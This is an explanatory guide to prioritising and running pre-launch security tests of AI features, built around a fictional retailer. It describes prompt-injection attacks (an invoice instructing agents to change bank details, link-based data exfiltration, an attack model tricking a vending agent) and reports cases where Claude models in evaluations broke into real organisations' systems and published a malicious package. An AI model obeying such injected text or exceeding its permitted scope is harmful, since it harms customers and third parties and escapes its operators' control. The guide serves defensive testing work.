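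Suppose Larkfield launches a feature with a flaw and plans to review the feature T days later. Suppose also that criminals exploit flaws like this one after a mean of m days, with the same risk every day. The chance that the flaw gets through one day unexploited is about 1 − 1/m. The chance that it gets through T days is that number multiplied by itself T times, which is close to exp(−T/m), where exp is the exponential function. This gives:

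chance of exploitation before the review = 1 − exp(−T/m)

A review 30 days after launch has a 39% chance of coming too late if m is 60 days and a 95% chance if m is 10 days.

By the same formula, Larkfield could keep the chance of exploitation below 5% only by finishing its review within about three days of launch if m is 60, or within about 12 hours if m is 10. Few companies could complete a review and repair the flaw in 12 hours, so most would have to do both before launch.

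Real attacks don't follow the formula closely. Famous products get a burst of attention at launch, which makes the first days riskier than the formula implies. An obscure product may be fairly safe until somebody posts working attack instructions, and then the risk jumps. An update can also introduce a flaw months after launch, which a test before launch can't catch.

The least realistic assumption is that criminals eventually exploit every flawed feature. If they exploit only one in ten, the chances fall to about 4% and 9.5%. The shorter interval still more than doubles the risk, but Larkfield might reasonably accept a 9.5% risk for a feature that could cost it a few hundred dollars.

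Nobody knows m for AI features either, and the Meta case alone isn't enough to estimate it, so the formula can't predict when criminals will attack a particular feature. It does show that a review date that made sense when attackers were slow can become useless when they speed up.

Delaying a launch for testing loses sales and keeps a useful feature from customers. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the feature could do.

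### Three questions about each feature

A company can make a first estimate of the harm an attack on a feature could cause by asking who can get text into the model's input, what private data the feature can reach, and what irreversible actions it can take. The company can answer these questions from the feature's design before testing anything.

Suppose Larkfield is planning three new features:

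| Feature | Who can put text in front of the model? | What private data can it reach? | What can it do that nobody can undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-recovery assistant | Anyone on the internet | Customers' accounts | Give a stranger an account and everything in it |
| Internal document search | Staff, and outsiders whose files Larkfield stores | Contracts and staff records | Reveal a confidential document |
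| Marketing text writer | Marketing staff | None | Little, because staff check the text before they publish it |

Companies can easily get the first question wrong. Larkfield's document search is for staff, but outsiders wrote some of the documents, such as suppliers' invoices and job applicants' CVs. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack on Salesforce's AI agent. The attacker put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries, and the agent read them when an employee later asked about that enquiry.

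The third question applies to leaks as well as payments and deletions, because a company can't take back information once a stranger has read it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. If an employee has to approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself. But it has already read the sensitive records, and they may leak some other way. OpenAI suggests comparing agents by the worst effect each can complete before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

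### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the access gives the agent something to steal, and the outside connection delivers it to the attacker. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Larkfield's email assistant has all three because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies.

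The outside connection is the easiest part to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web address, load an image or show the user a link, and any of these can carry stolen data. The parts can also come from different suppliers. A user might connect one tool that reads private files and another that opens web pages, and neither supplier would know about the combination.

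Willison doubts that filters can make the combination safe. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. A thief could get Larkfield's assistant to redirect an armchair without any data leaving the company.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers this case. It builds on the trifecta and on a 2019 rule for programmers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, that rule allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

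Meta's version says that in any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a customer's address or a bank balance. A new session starts without the text from the previous one. Meta says an agent shouldn't work alone if a task needs all three properties in one session. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check.

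Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages a user's email. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer can remove C by letting the assistant send messages only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Larkfield's assistant has to read strangers' emails and look up their orders, so it needs A and B, and C is the property to restrict.

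An agent's properties can also change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web first and lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That would stop it from sending data out, but an instruction from a web page would still be in its context. Larkfield would therefore also have to prevent the agent from changing internal records.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

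Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only things of little consequence, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

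Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer may not consider a system sensitive if it holds no private data. An agent that reads public comments and updates Larkfield's website has no private data, yet a stranger could use it to change the price of every sofa. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society that also contained no private data, but its AI agents read each other's messages and had tools for committing crimes. Developers would catch such cases more reliably by asking what irreversible actions a feature can take than by asking whether it has private data.

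The Rule of Two can also fail when several agents work together. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. Each agent kept to the rule, but the one that read suppliers' emails passed text to others that could see private records and act on them. Alhindi sent the team an invoice containing an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and that agent changed the details in 7.

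Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent. He tested one team and one email with an older, small model, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A company should apply the rule to everything a piece of text can reach, rather than to one agent at a time.

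Human approval, Meta's solution for agents that need all three properties, may not reliably stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. The researchers replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

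Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But even if people were three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. Approval may work better for a few large decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons other than safety. If an employee has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day, the company should treat the agent as having all three properties.

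The Rule of Two is still a good way to find the features that need attention, but it can't rank them. A company may have ten features with all three properties and time to test only four.

### Ranking features by the loss a test avoids

To put the features in order, a company can estimate how much loss each day of testing would prevent:

loss avoided per tester-day = (chance of exploitation × loss × share of flaws the test finds) ÷ tester-days

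The chance of exploitation is the chance that criminals use a flaw before the company would otherwise have found it. The loss should include customers' losses, or the company will neglect features that mainly endanger other people. A tester-day is one day of work by one tester.

Here are invented figures for Larkfield's three features:

| Feature | Chance of exploitation | Loss | Share of flaws found | Tester-days | Loss avoided per tester-day |
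|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-recovery assistant | 0.10 | $5 million | 0.7 | 5 | $70,000 |
| Internal document search | 0.05 | $1 million | 0.5 | 5 | $5,000 |
| Marketing text writer | 0.20 | $50,000 | 0.8 | 2 | $4,000 |

The marketing writer is the likeliest to be misused and the quickest to test, but it comes last because so little depends on it.

The account-recovery assistant's lead is hard to overturn. It would tie with document search only if its chance of exploitation were about 0.7% instead of 10%. If Larkfield had overestimated both the chance and the loss by a factor of three, the assistant would still be ahead, but a third error of that size in the same direction would put it behind.

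The order of the other two features, document search and the marketing writer, is much less certain. They tie if the chance for document search is 4% instead of 5%, if its test takes 6.25 days instead of five, or if misuse of the marketing writer would cost $62,500. Larkfield can't estimate any of these numbers that precisely, so it should treat the two features as equal and first test whichever is more convenient.

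If attackers moved faster, every test would be more valuable, but the order of the tests might not change. If the mean time to exploitation fell to a third for every feature, the chances of exploitation before a review would rise to about 27%, 14% and 49% for the three features. The loss avoided per tester-day would be about $190,000, $14,000 and $10,000. Larkfield would have more reason to pay for extra testers, but they would still start with the same feature.

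If one attack on a feature could bankrupt Larkfield, the company should test that feature early, even if the calculation ranks it low because its average loss is small.

### Do invented probabilities give false precision?

The $70,000 estimate depends on a guess, because nobody knows whether the chance of exploitation is 10% or 1%. Multiplying that guess by a dollar figure makes it look like a measurement, so Larkfield shouldn't put the result in a budget or tell its directors that the test saved that amount.

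But any order of testing depends on similar guesses. If the manager labels the features "high", "medium" and "low" risk, each label also combines a chance with a loss, and colleagues can't see which of the two they disagree about. With numbers, someone can point out that Larkfield already limits refunds to $200, and the team can correct the estimated loss.

The chance of exploitation is the weakest of the four inputs, because nobody has published how often criminals exploit new AI features. Larkfield knows more about the possible loss, since it can count its customers' accounts and look up what a refund costs. It can check how much the ranking depends on this input by giving every feature the same chance. At 10% each, the results are $70,000, $10,000 and $2,000, so the order doesn't change.

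A more serious problem with the method is that people can adjust the guesses to get the answer they want. A team in a hurry to launch could lower the chance from 10% to 0.5%, which would send its feature to the back of the queue, and nobody could prove the team wrong. Writing down a range and a reason for each guess makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Larkfield could therefore set a minimum amount of testing for any feature that has all three of Meta's properties, regardless of the calculated result.

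### The order of tests within one feature

The same reasoning applies to the tests within a feature. Suppose the first half-day of testing the account-recovery assistant would find 30% of its flaws, and the other four and a half days would find another 40%. The first half-day would avoid losses at a rate of $300,000 a day, and the remaining days at about $44,000 a day. Larkfield should therefore begin with quick tests that could reveal the most damaging flaws.

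For most features that can act on accounts or data, a sensible order is:

1. Authorisation checks outside the model
2. Indirect prompt injection that reaches tools
3. Routes by which data can leave
4. Exposed components and keys
5. Offensive output

#### Authorisation checks outside the model

These checks come first because they limit the damage from almost every other flaw. If the server blocks changes to another person's account, the attack fails however the attacker got the model to request the change. Without that check, the attacker may not need to trick the model at all, as the thefts through Meta's support assistant showed.

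*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training the model can make attacks succeed less often but can't guarantee that it will act only on authorised requests.

Alhindi measured how much it helps to limit the functions an agent can call, using a standard set of prompt injection tests called AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every available function, and 7% of the time when the system allowed only the functions each task needed. The 7% figure is close to a best case, because Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's own solutions, and a real developer would probably allow more.

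All the attacks that still succeeded used functions the agent needed for its task. In about half of them, the agent was allowed to send money so it could pay a bill, and it paid the attacker instead. So Larkfield's tests must cover the details of an action as well as the action itself. The assistant may be allowed to issue refunds, but the server should still reject a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order.

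Such limits can make an agent less useful. When not under attack, Alhindi's restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks and the unrestricted one completed 68%, though the difference could be due to chance. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites a similar drop for CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from changing what the agent does. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

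#### Indirect prompt injection that reaches tools

Once Larkfield knows which actions the server blocks, it can test what a stranger can do with the rest. Injections that lead to an action, such as a refund, a changed address or a message to another customer, are more urgent to test than those that only make the model write something strange.

Within this group, Larkfield should start with attacks that work without any mistake by the victim. Microsoft rates flaws in its own AI products in a similar order. It rates an injection "Critical" if it steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf without the user doing anything, but only "Important" if the user has to click something.

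Coding agents that run on a developer's computer should be among the first features companies test. These agents often have the same permissions as the developer, so no separate check can tell the developer's commands from an attacker's.

#### Routes by which data can leave

Companies should usually test for attacks that change an account before attacks that steal data, because changing an account often gives the attacker the data too. Google's rewards for outside researchers follow the same order. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in its main products, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. These amounts reflect Google's priorities, not measured losses. Larkfield's document search can't change anything, so Larkfield should test the ways data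 could leave it right after checking who may read which document.

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making a product much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from June 2026 that restricts outside connections. This makes it harder for stolen data to leave, but doesn't stop an injection from reaching the model.

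Attackers can get data out through routes that look harmless. In the Salesforce attack, the agent could load images only from approved web domains, but one approved domain's registration had expired, so the researchers bought it. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The tool could email users at their own addresses without approval, and images in those emails could send data to an attacker when the user opened the message.

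The researcher Ayush Paul found an even less obvious way to extract a user's data from Anthropic's Claude chatbot. Claude could not make up a web address and visit it, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out their name. He could then read the name from the links Claude followed. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

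#### Exposed components and keys

This test comes fourth because of its timing, not because the flaws are minor. Attackers can start exploiting a newly published flaw within a day, so a check run three weeks before launch would be out of date by launch day. Larkfield should check its components close to launch and keep checking afterwards. Its ordinary security staff can often do this while others test the assistant.

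If nobody has ever checked the servers, Larkfield should do a quick version of this test first. It may take only a few minutes to find a notebook or model server that anyone on the internet can use without logging in.

OpenAI recommends working out which services a thief could reach with each key. The tester should also try to cancel the keys, because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel a key it has already passed to another service.

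#### Offensive output

Tests for offensive output come last because it usually does the least harm. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers got it to swear. A customer who does this may embarrass the company but doesn't gain access to anyone's account.

Large companies treat such problems separately from security flaws. Microsoft doesn't give them severity ratings, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful answers that people could already find online. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors' policies on reports from outside researchers. Only 27% of the policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, compared with 71% for prompt injection.

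The same study contains the best argument against putting this test last. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most of the incidents involved harmful or misleading content, so vendors may be neglecting the most common failures. But the incidents date from before 2025, when fewer assistants could act on accounts. Public incidents may also overrepresent offensive replies, because anyone can post a screenshot of one, while a company may never disclose a theft. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each incident caused.

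### When offensive output should come first

A company whose reputation depends on what it says in public may need to reverse the order. Suppose the marketing writer belonged to a children's brand and published its text without review, so that one obscene post could cost $1 million in cancelled contracts. With the other figures unchanged, testing it would avoid $80,000 in losses per tester-day, more than testing Larkfield's account-recovery assistant would. The two features would rank equally if the post cost $875,000.

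In regulated uses, a chatbot's text alone can cause harm. A pharmacy's chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, and a lender's assistant could discourage applicants of a particular ethnicity. Both could happen without access to private data or tools, even if every authorisation check worked. These companies should first test for output that could injure someone or break the law, which is often polite. If the pharmacy later lets its chatbot order prescriptions, it should give testing of authorisation checks equal priority.

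## How is an AI feature tested before launch?

Suppose Larkfield had tested its email assistant in the last two weeks of February 2026, before opening it to customers on 2 March. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds. The test would have had eight steps, and the fourth would have found the missing account check that let a thief redirect an armchair in April.

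| Step | Who does it | Working days | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the feature | Engineer and security tester | 0.5 | Diagram of inputs, data and tools |
| 2. List what must never happen | Heads of support, finance and security | 0.5 | Numbered rules |
| 3. Build a copy with fake records | Engineer | 2 | Saved settings and fake data |
| 4. Test software and permissions | Security tester | 1 | Each request and the server's response |
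| 5. Run known attacks | Security tester | 1 | Success rate for each rule |
| 6. Adapt attacks to the feature | Security tester, with software running overnight | 2 | Transcripts of successes and a count of failures |
| 7. Fix the flaws | Engineers | 2 | Cause and remedy for each flaw |
| 8. Rerun everything | Security tester | 1 | Results before and after the fixes |

The times are rough estimates for a small feature. A bank's assistant would take much longer.

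### Mapping the feature and deciding what must never happen

The engineer and the tester begin by listing everything the model reads. The list includes emails, attachments, and the delivery notes that customers type at checkout, which the assistant reads when it looks up an order. A stranger could use a delivery note to give the model instructions without sending an email. Testers would probably miss this route later if it weren't on the list, because they attack the inputs they know about. The pair also record which access key each tool uses, and find that the order lookup's key gives access to every customer's records.

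The next step is to decide what would count as a failure. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations. They advise testers to start from the harm an attack could cause and work backwards to the ways of causing it. Larkfield's managers agree on four rules for the assistant:

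1. It never reveals details from another customer's account.
2. It never changes another customer's order.
3. It never sends a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order.
4. It never refunds more than $20 unless the warehouse has recorded a return.

Testers can check each of these in a database or a mailbox. A vaguer rule, such as "the assistant must resist manipulation", would leave them arguing about whether an attack had worked.

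The meeting also reveals disagreements about policy, which no technical test can find. For example, support staff sometimes refund a different card when a customer's old one has expired. The managers decide to leave those refunds to staff.

Microsoft's testers play attackers and also ordinary users who run into a problem by accident. At Larkfield, such a user might be a customer who mistypes an order number and receives a stranger's address.

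### A copy with fake customers

The copy has the same model version, system prompt, filters and permissions as the real assistant, but its customers are invented. A dummy payment service records refunds without paying them, and a dummy mail server keeps every reply. The engineer gives each fake customer a street name that appears nowhere else, so a program can search the replies for leaked addresses. The program would miss a street name the model had encoded or split up, so the tester also reads a sample of the replies.

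Building the copy can reveal things missing from the diagram. Larkfield's engineer finds that the assistant won't start without a key to the company's mailing list, even though it shouldn't need that access.

An attack developed on a good copy can work on the real system. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated version, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order another item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled a customer's order. This was only one system, but an attacker who can build or guess at a copy of Larkfield's assistant could practise in the same way.

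### Keeping the test away from real systems

The copy must not be connected to real customers, payments or companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to break into a fictional computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online.

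Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude affected real systems. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online, took passwords and keys, and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In another test, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. When the report was published, Anthropic had been in touch with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

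Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models. By September it had concluded that the models also dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. The explanation matters a great deal to companies that train models, but for a company that only wants to test safely, the remedy is a properly isolated network either way. Anthropic believes this would have prevented all of the incidents.

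Larkfield's assistant is much less likely to do this, because the Claude models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking and had instructions to break into something. But Larkfield's attack software has similar instructions. The assistant could also do damage without misbehaving, if the engineer leaves a real payment key in a settings file and the test refunds go through.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers who use its models without those safeguards, and most of them suit a small company too. The test environment should have no internet access except to the model itself, and somebody should confirm this before every test. At Larkfield, the engineer can check by trying to open a public website from inside the copy, which should fail. A dummy web server inside the test network can record any data the assistant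 tries to send out.

Anthropic also tells testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if a configuration mistake gives the model access. "You do not have internet access" would become false, and the model may then conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the exercise. Testers should also check that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target may look for another. A monitor should stop any run that leaves the permitted area.

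NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) adds that testers should use machines they can discard afterwards and allow connections only to a short list of approved addresses. They should use AI to attack a system only where a stray action couldn't harm anything critical. This guidance is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the one under test.

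### Permissions and ordinary software

Once the copy is sealed off, the tester bypasses the model and calls the tools directly. Acting as one fake customer, they send 20 requests that name another customer's order. The server should refuse them all, but it allows five, which look up or change the order. Refunds pass the test because the payment code already checks who owns the order and which card paid for it.

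This step can find flaws that the model's refusals hide. If the model refuses a suspicious request 99 times out of 100, someone who tests only by email could conclude that the server is checking requests properly. Ordinary code also usually returns the same result each time, so the tester rarely needs to repeat a request. Engineers can save the requests and rerun them automatically whenever the code changes.

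The tester then looks for outdated components and exposed keys. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing service that used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and use the service to reach Microsoft's internal systems, a flaw that no prompt would have revealed. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut off its access to the network. At Larkfield, the equivalent component is the library that extracts text from customers' PDFs.

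### Known attacks, then adapted ones

Next the tester runs 200 attacks from public sources such as AgentDojo and PyRIT, a free toolkit that Microsoft's red team developed to automate its attacks. The tester hides them in emails, attachments and delivery notes. An attack counts as successful if the dummy payment service or mail server shows that the assistant broke a rule or paid a refund that the customer didn't deserve, whatever the assistant claimed in its reply.

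Running known attacks is the easiest way to find the flaws that outsiders will probably try first, such as the old flaws Rehberger found again in Antigravity. The tester can skip attacks the model can't follow. For example, some small models can't read encoded text, so an encoded instruction would do nothing.

Larkfield should report the results for each rule separately. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that five attacks on an agent succeeded 57% of the time on average. One made the agent send a harmless email, and another made it run a malicious program on the user's computer. A manager can learn very little about the danger from an average of the two.

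The same experiments show why a test should include new attacks as well as known ones. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the model behind the agent, using some of the tasks to develop them and others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. When NIST tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%. The model dates from October 2024, so newer ones may do much better against these particular attacks. But real attackers can adapt and retry, so a test without new attacks or repeated attempts will tend to make the feature look safer than it is.

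At Larkfield, the tester reads the assistant's replies and notices that it is more likely to follow instructions in text that looks like a forwarded note from staff. The tester writes several attacks that exploit this weakness. Overnight, an attack program produces variations, checks which tools the assistant uses in response, and revises the wording.

A human tester can also combine weaknesses that each look minor. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script to call those functions, and running the script gave them private user data. Testing one technique at a time could have missed this attack.

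The tester saves the full text of every successful attack, the model version and each tool call, because engineers need to reproduce an attack before they can fix the weakness behind it. The tester also withholds some of the attacks from the engineers until the final step. Otherwise the engineers might block the exact wording and leave the weakness in place.

### Fixing the flaws and rerunning the tests

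The tester's report lists more than a hundred successful attacks, which the engineers trace to two causes. The server doesn't check who owns an order before looking it up or changing it, and nothing except the system prompt stops the assistant from refunding furniture that the customer has kept. This step is useful mainly because grouping the attacks by cause gives the engineers a short list of repairs.

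The engineers make both repairs in ordinary code. The server now compares the order with the account that sent the email, and the payment service requires a recorded return for any refund above $20. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model can produce any output once it has read untrusted text. A rule in the system prompt, though quicker to add, therefore can't be the only protection.

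The tester then reruns every test, including those the assistant passed the first time, because a repair can introduce a new flaw. The tester also spends part of the day adapting attacks to the repaired version. Finally, they send the assistant 200 ordinary emails to check that it still does its job, including granting valid refunds. OpenAI points out that a model can look safer simply by refusing more requests.

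These are Larkfield's invented results:

| What the tester counted | Before fixes | After fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests that reached another customer's order | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Known attacks that revealed another customer's details | 8 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Known attacks that won an undeserved refund | 6 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Adapted attacks that revealed another customer's details | 66 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
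| Adapted attacks that won an undeserved refund | 45 of 300 | 12 of 300 |
| Ordinary emails handled correctly | 188 of 200 | 182 of 200 |

The account check worked against both kinds of attack. Known attacks now obtain a refund only 0.5% of the time, but adapted ones still succeed 4% of the time. All 12 of those refunds were for $20 or less, which the managers' rule allows without a return. A better prompt might reduce the number, but limiting each customer to one no-return refund a year would do more to contain the loss.

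The repairs also made the assistant fail six more ordinary emails than before, all from customers who had written from an address that wasn't on their account. Larkfield can send those customers to its staff. Relaxing the check for them would be a mistake, since a thief's email would look the same.

### Attack software, human experts and bug bounties

OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red are the strongest evidence for automated red teaming. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting attacks while still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on indirect prompt injection scenarios it had not been trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

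That is a large gap, but OpenAI was testing its own system, and its account doesn't include how long the humans worked or how many attempts each side made. The scenarios also suited software because they came with a fixed goal and a defined place to put the attack, so the first two steps were already done.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which afterwards failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is an improvement, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle attack methods it has never seen. A company that builds on such a model still has to test its own tools and permissions. Larkfield couldn't use GPT-Red for this because OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

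The software available to Larkfield is weaker but still useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that PyRIT moved Microsoft's team from fully manual testing to testing "supported by automation", and that it can repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. They also found that models can detect simple problems, such as hate speech in a reply, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Their paper presents lessons and case studies and doesn't count the flaws that people and software each found, so it can't show which is better. A team that plans to use PyRIT on an agent can consult Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which includes an analysis of the tool's gaps.

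Bug bounties bring in people with different habits and their own old exploits. The closest measurement of what they add comes from a public competition described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and they succeeded against all 13. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on the weaker models were less likely to work on the more resistant ones. A furniture shop's bounty would attract far fewer people, and many of them would probably report the same easy-to-find flaw.

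| | Attack software | Human experts | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per attempt, after setup | High per day | Payment per accepted flaw, plus time to read reports |
| Coverage | Many variations on a known goal | Unusual combinations and mistakes in the company's assumptions | Wide but unpredictable |
| Repeatability | High | Low, unless testers save each attack | Low, unless the company turns reports into tests |
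| Best time | Before launch and after every change | Before launch and before major changes | After launch, or earlier on a private copy |

Suppose each automated attempt costs 20 cents in model fees and an outside expert charges $1,500 a day. Larkfield could make 3,000 attempts for $600, or hire the expert for five days for $7,500. The software is better for trying thousands of wordings, but the expert is more likely to ask why the assistant reads delivery notes at all.

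The three work best together. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how outside experts' findings can become the basis for automated tests. Larkfield could likewise take a single attack from its tester or a bounty report and run hundreds of variations of it whenever it changes the assistant. A public bounty can't replace the test before launch, because customers are already using the feature by the time somebody reports a flaw.

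### What the OWASP and NIST guides add

OWASP's guides are more useful to a team with a launch date because OWASP has finished and published several of them. OWASP (2025) released the first version of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. It contains repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data, and Larkfield's tester could use many of them for steps four and five. The guide also covers problems beyond security, such as bias and false statements, so a team in a hurry has to choose which tests to run.

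The best checklist for the permissions step is OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels, and OWASP recommends at least the second level for most systems in production, including those that customers use. One requirement is that an agent's credentials change on a fixed schedule. A tester can verify this in minutes, but few people would think of it while writing attack emails. Testers can't invent new attacks by following a checklist, so the sixth step is still necessary even if a feature meets every requirement.

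OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Manual should help most with that step. Version 1.0 sets out eight phases of testing and follows a red teaming guide from January 2025. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described it on 1 July as newly released and open for public comment, so the details may change. OWASP has a separate list of the ten main risks for agents. According to Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface*, the first is attacks that change an agent's goal, and the second is misuse of its tools. These are also the main dangers for Larkfield. A company that hires outside testers can use OWASP's criteria to compare them.

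NIST's most relevant documents are still drafts. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a new edition of its catalogue of attacks and defences for comment until 18 December. It concentrates on agents, and its index of attacks on them could help a tester look for gaps in a test plan. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. It would help a large company that tests many kinds of AI, but Larkfield already has its goals as four rules. NIST also has a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models.

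Two other NIST projects will matter more once they are complete. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the US government's standard list of security controls to particular uses, including assistants and single agents. By October 2026, NIST had released only an outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. The *Cyber SI Profile*, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, was still under review.

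US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as required by a presidential order of 29 September 2026. NIST's SI guidance therefore applies to an ordinary support assistant. Its older publications still use "AI".

NIST's work on hijacked agents is the most practical thing it offers Larkfield for now. NIST has published its improved version of AgentDojo, including the tests in which an attacker runs a program, copies a user's files or sends personalised scam emails.

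### Two days, two weeks or two months

| Time | What to do | What to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | Short map and rules, permission tests, exposed components, a few injections aimed at refunds and address changes | Large attack collections, attack software, offensive output |
| Two weeks | All eight steps once | Outside experts, a second round of fixes, rare languages and file types |
| Two months | All eight steps at least twice, with outside experts and a private bounty on the copy | Very little, apart from tests that don't fit the feature |

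If Larkfield's team has two days, it should spend the first morning on the map and the rules. That afternoon, the tester can check permissions with only two fake customers, a dummy payment service and a sealed network. They should also look for servers and keys that outsiders can reach. On the second morning, they can try about 20 injections, several times each, against the tools that move money or goods, which leaves the afternoon for repairs.

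If an afternoon isn't long enough to fix a missing account check, Larkfield could switch off the order and refund tools, let the assistant answer general questions from the help pages, and add the tools after a proper test. This is a better way to save time than skipping the tools' permission tests. The team should also keep the test isolated, because people in a hurry are more likely to copy real keys and customer records into it.

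Two weeks is enough for the full procedure, but only if the engineers keep the last three days free to fix flaws and rerun the tests. Otherwise, the company would launch the feature with flaws it had found but not fixed.

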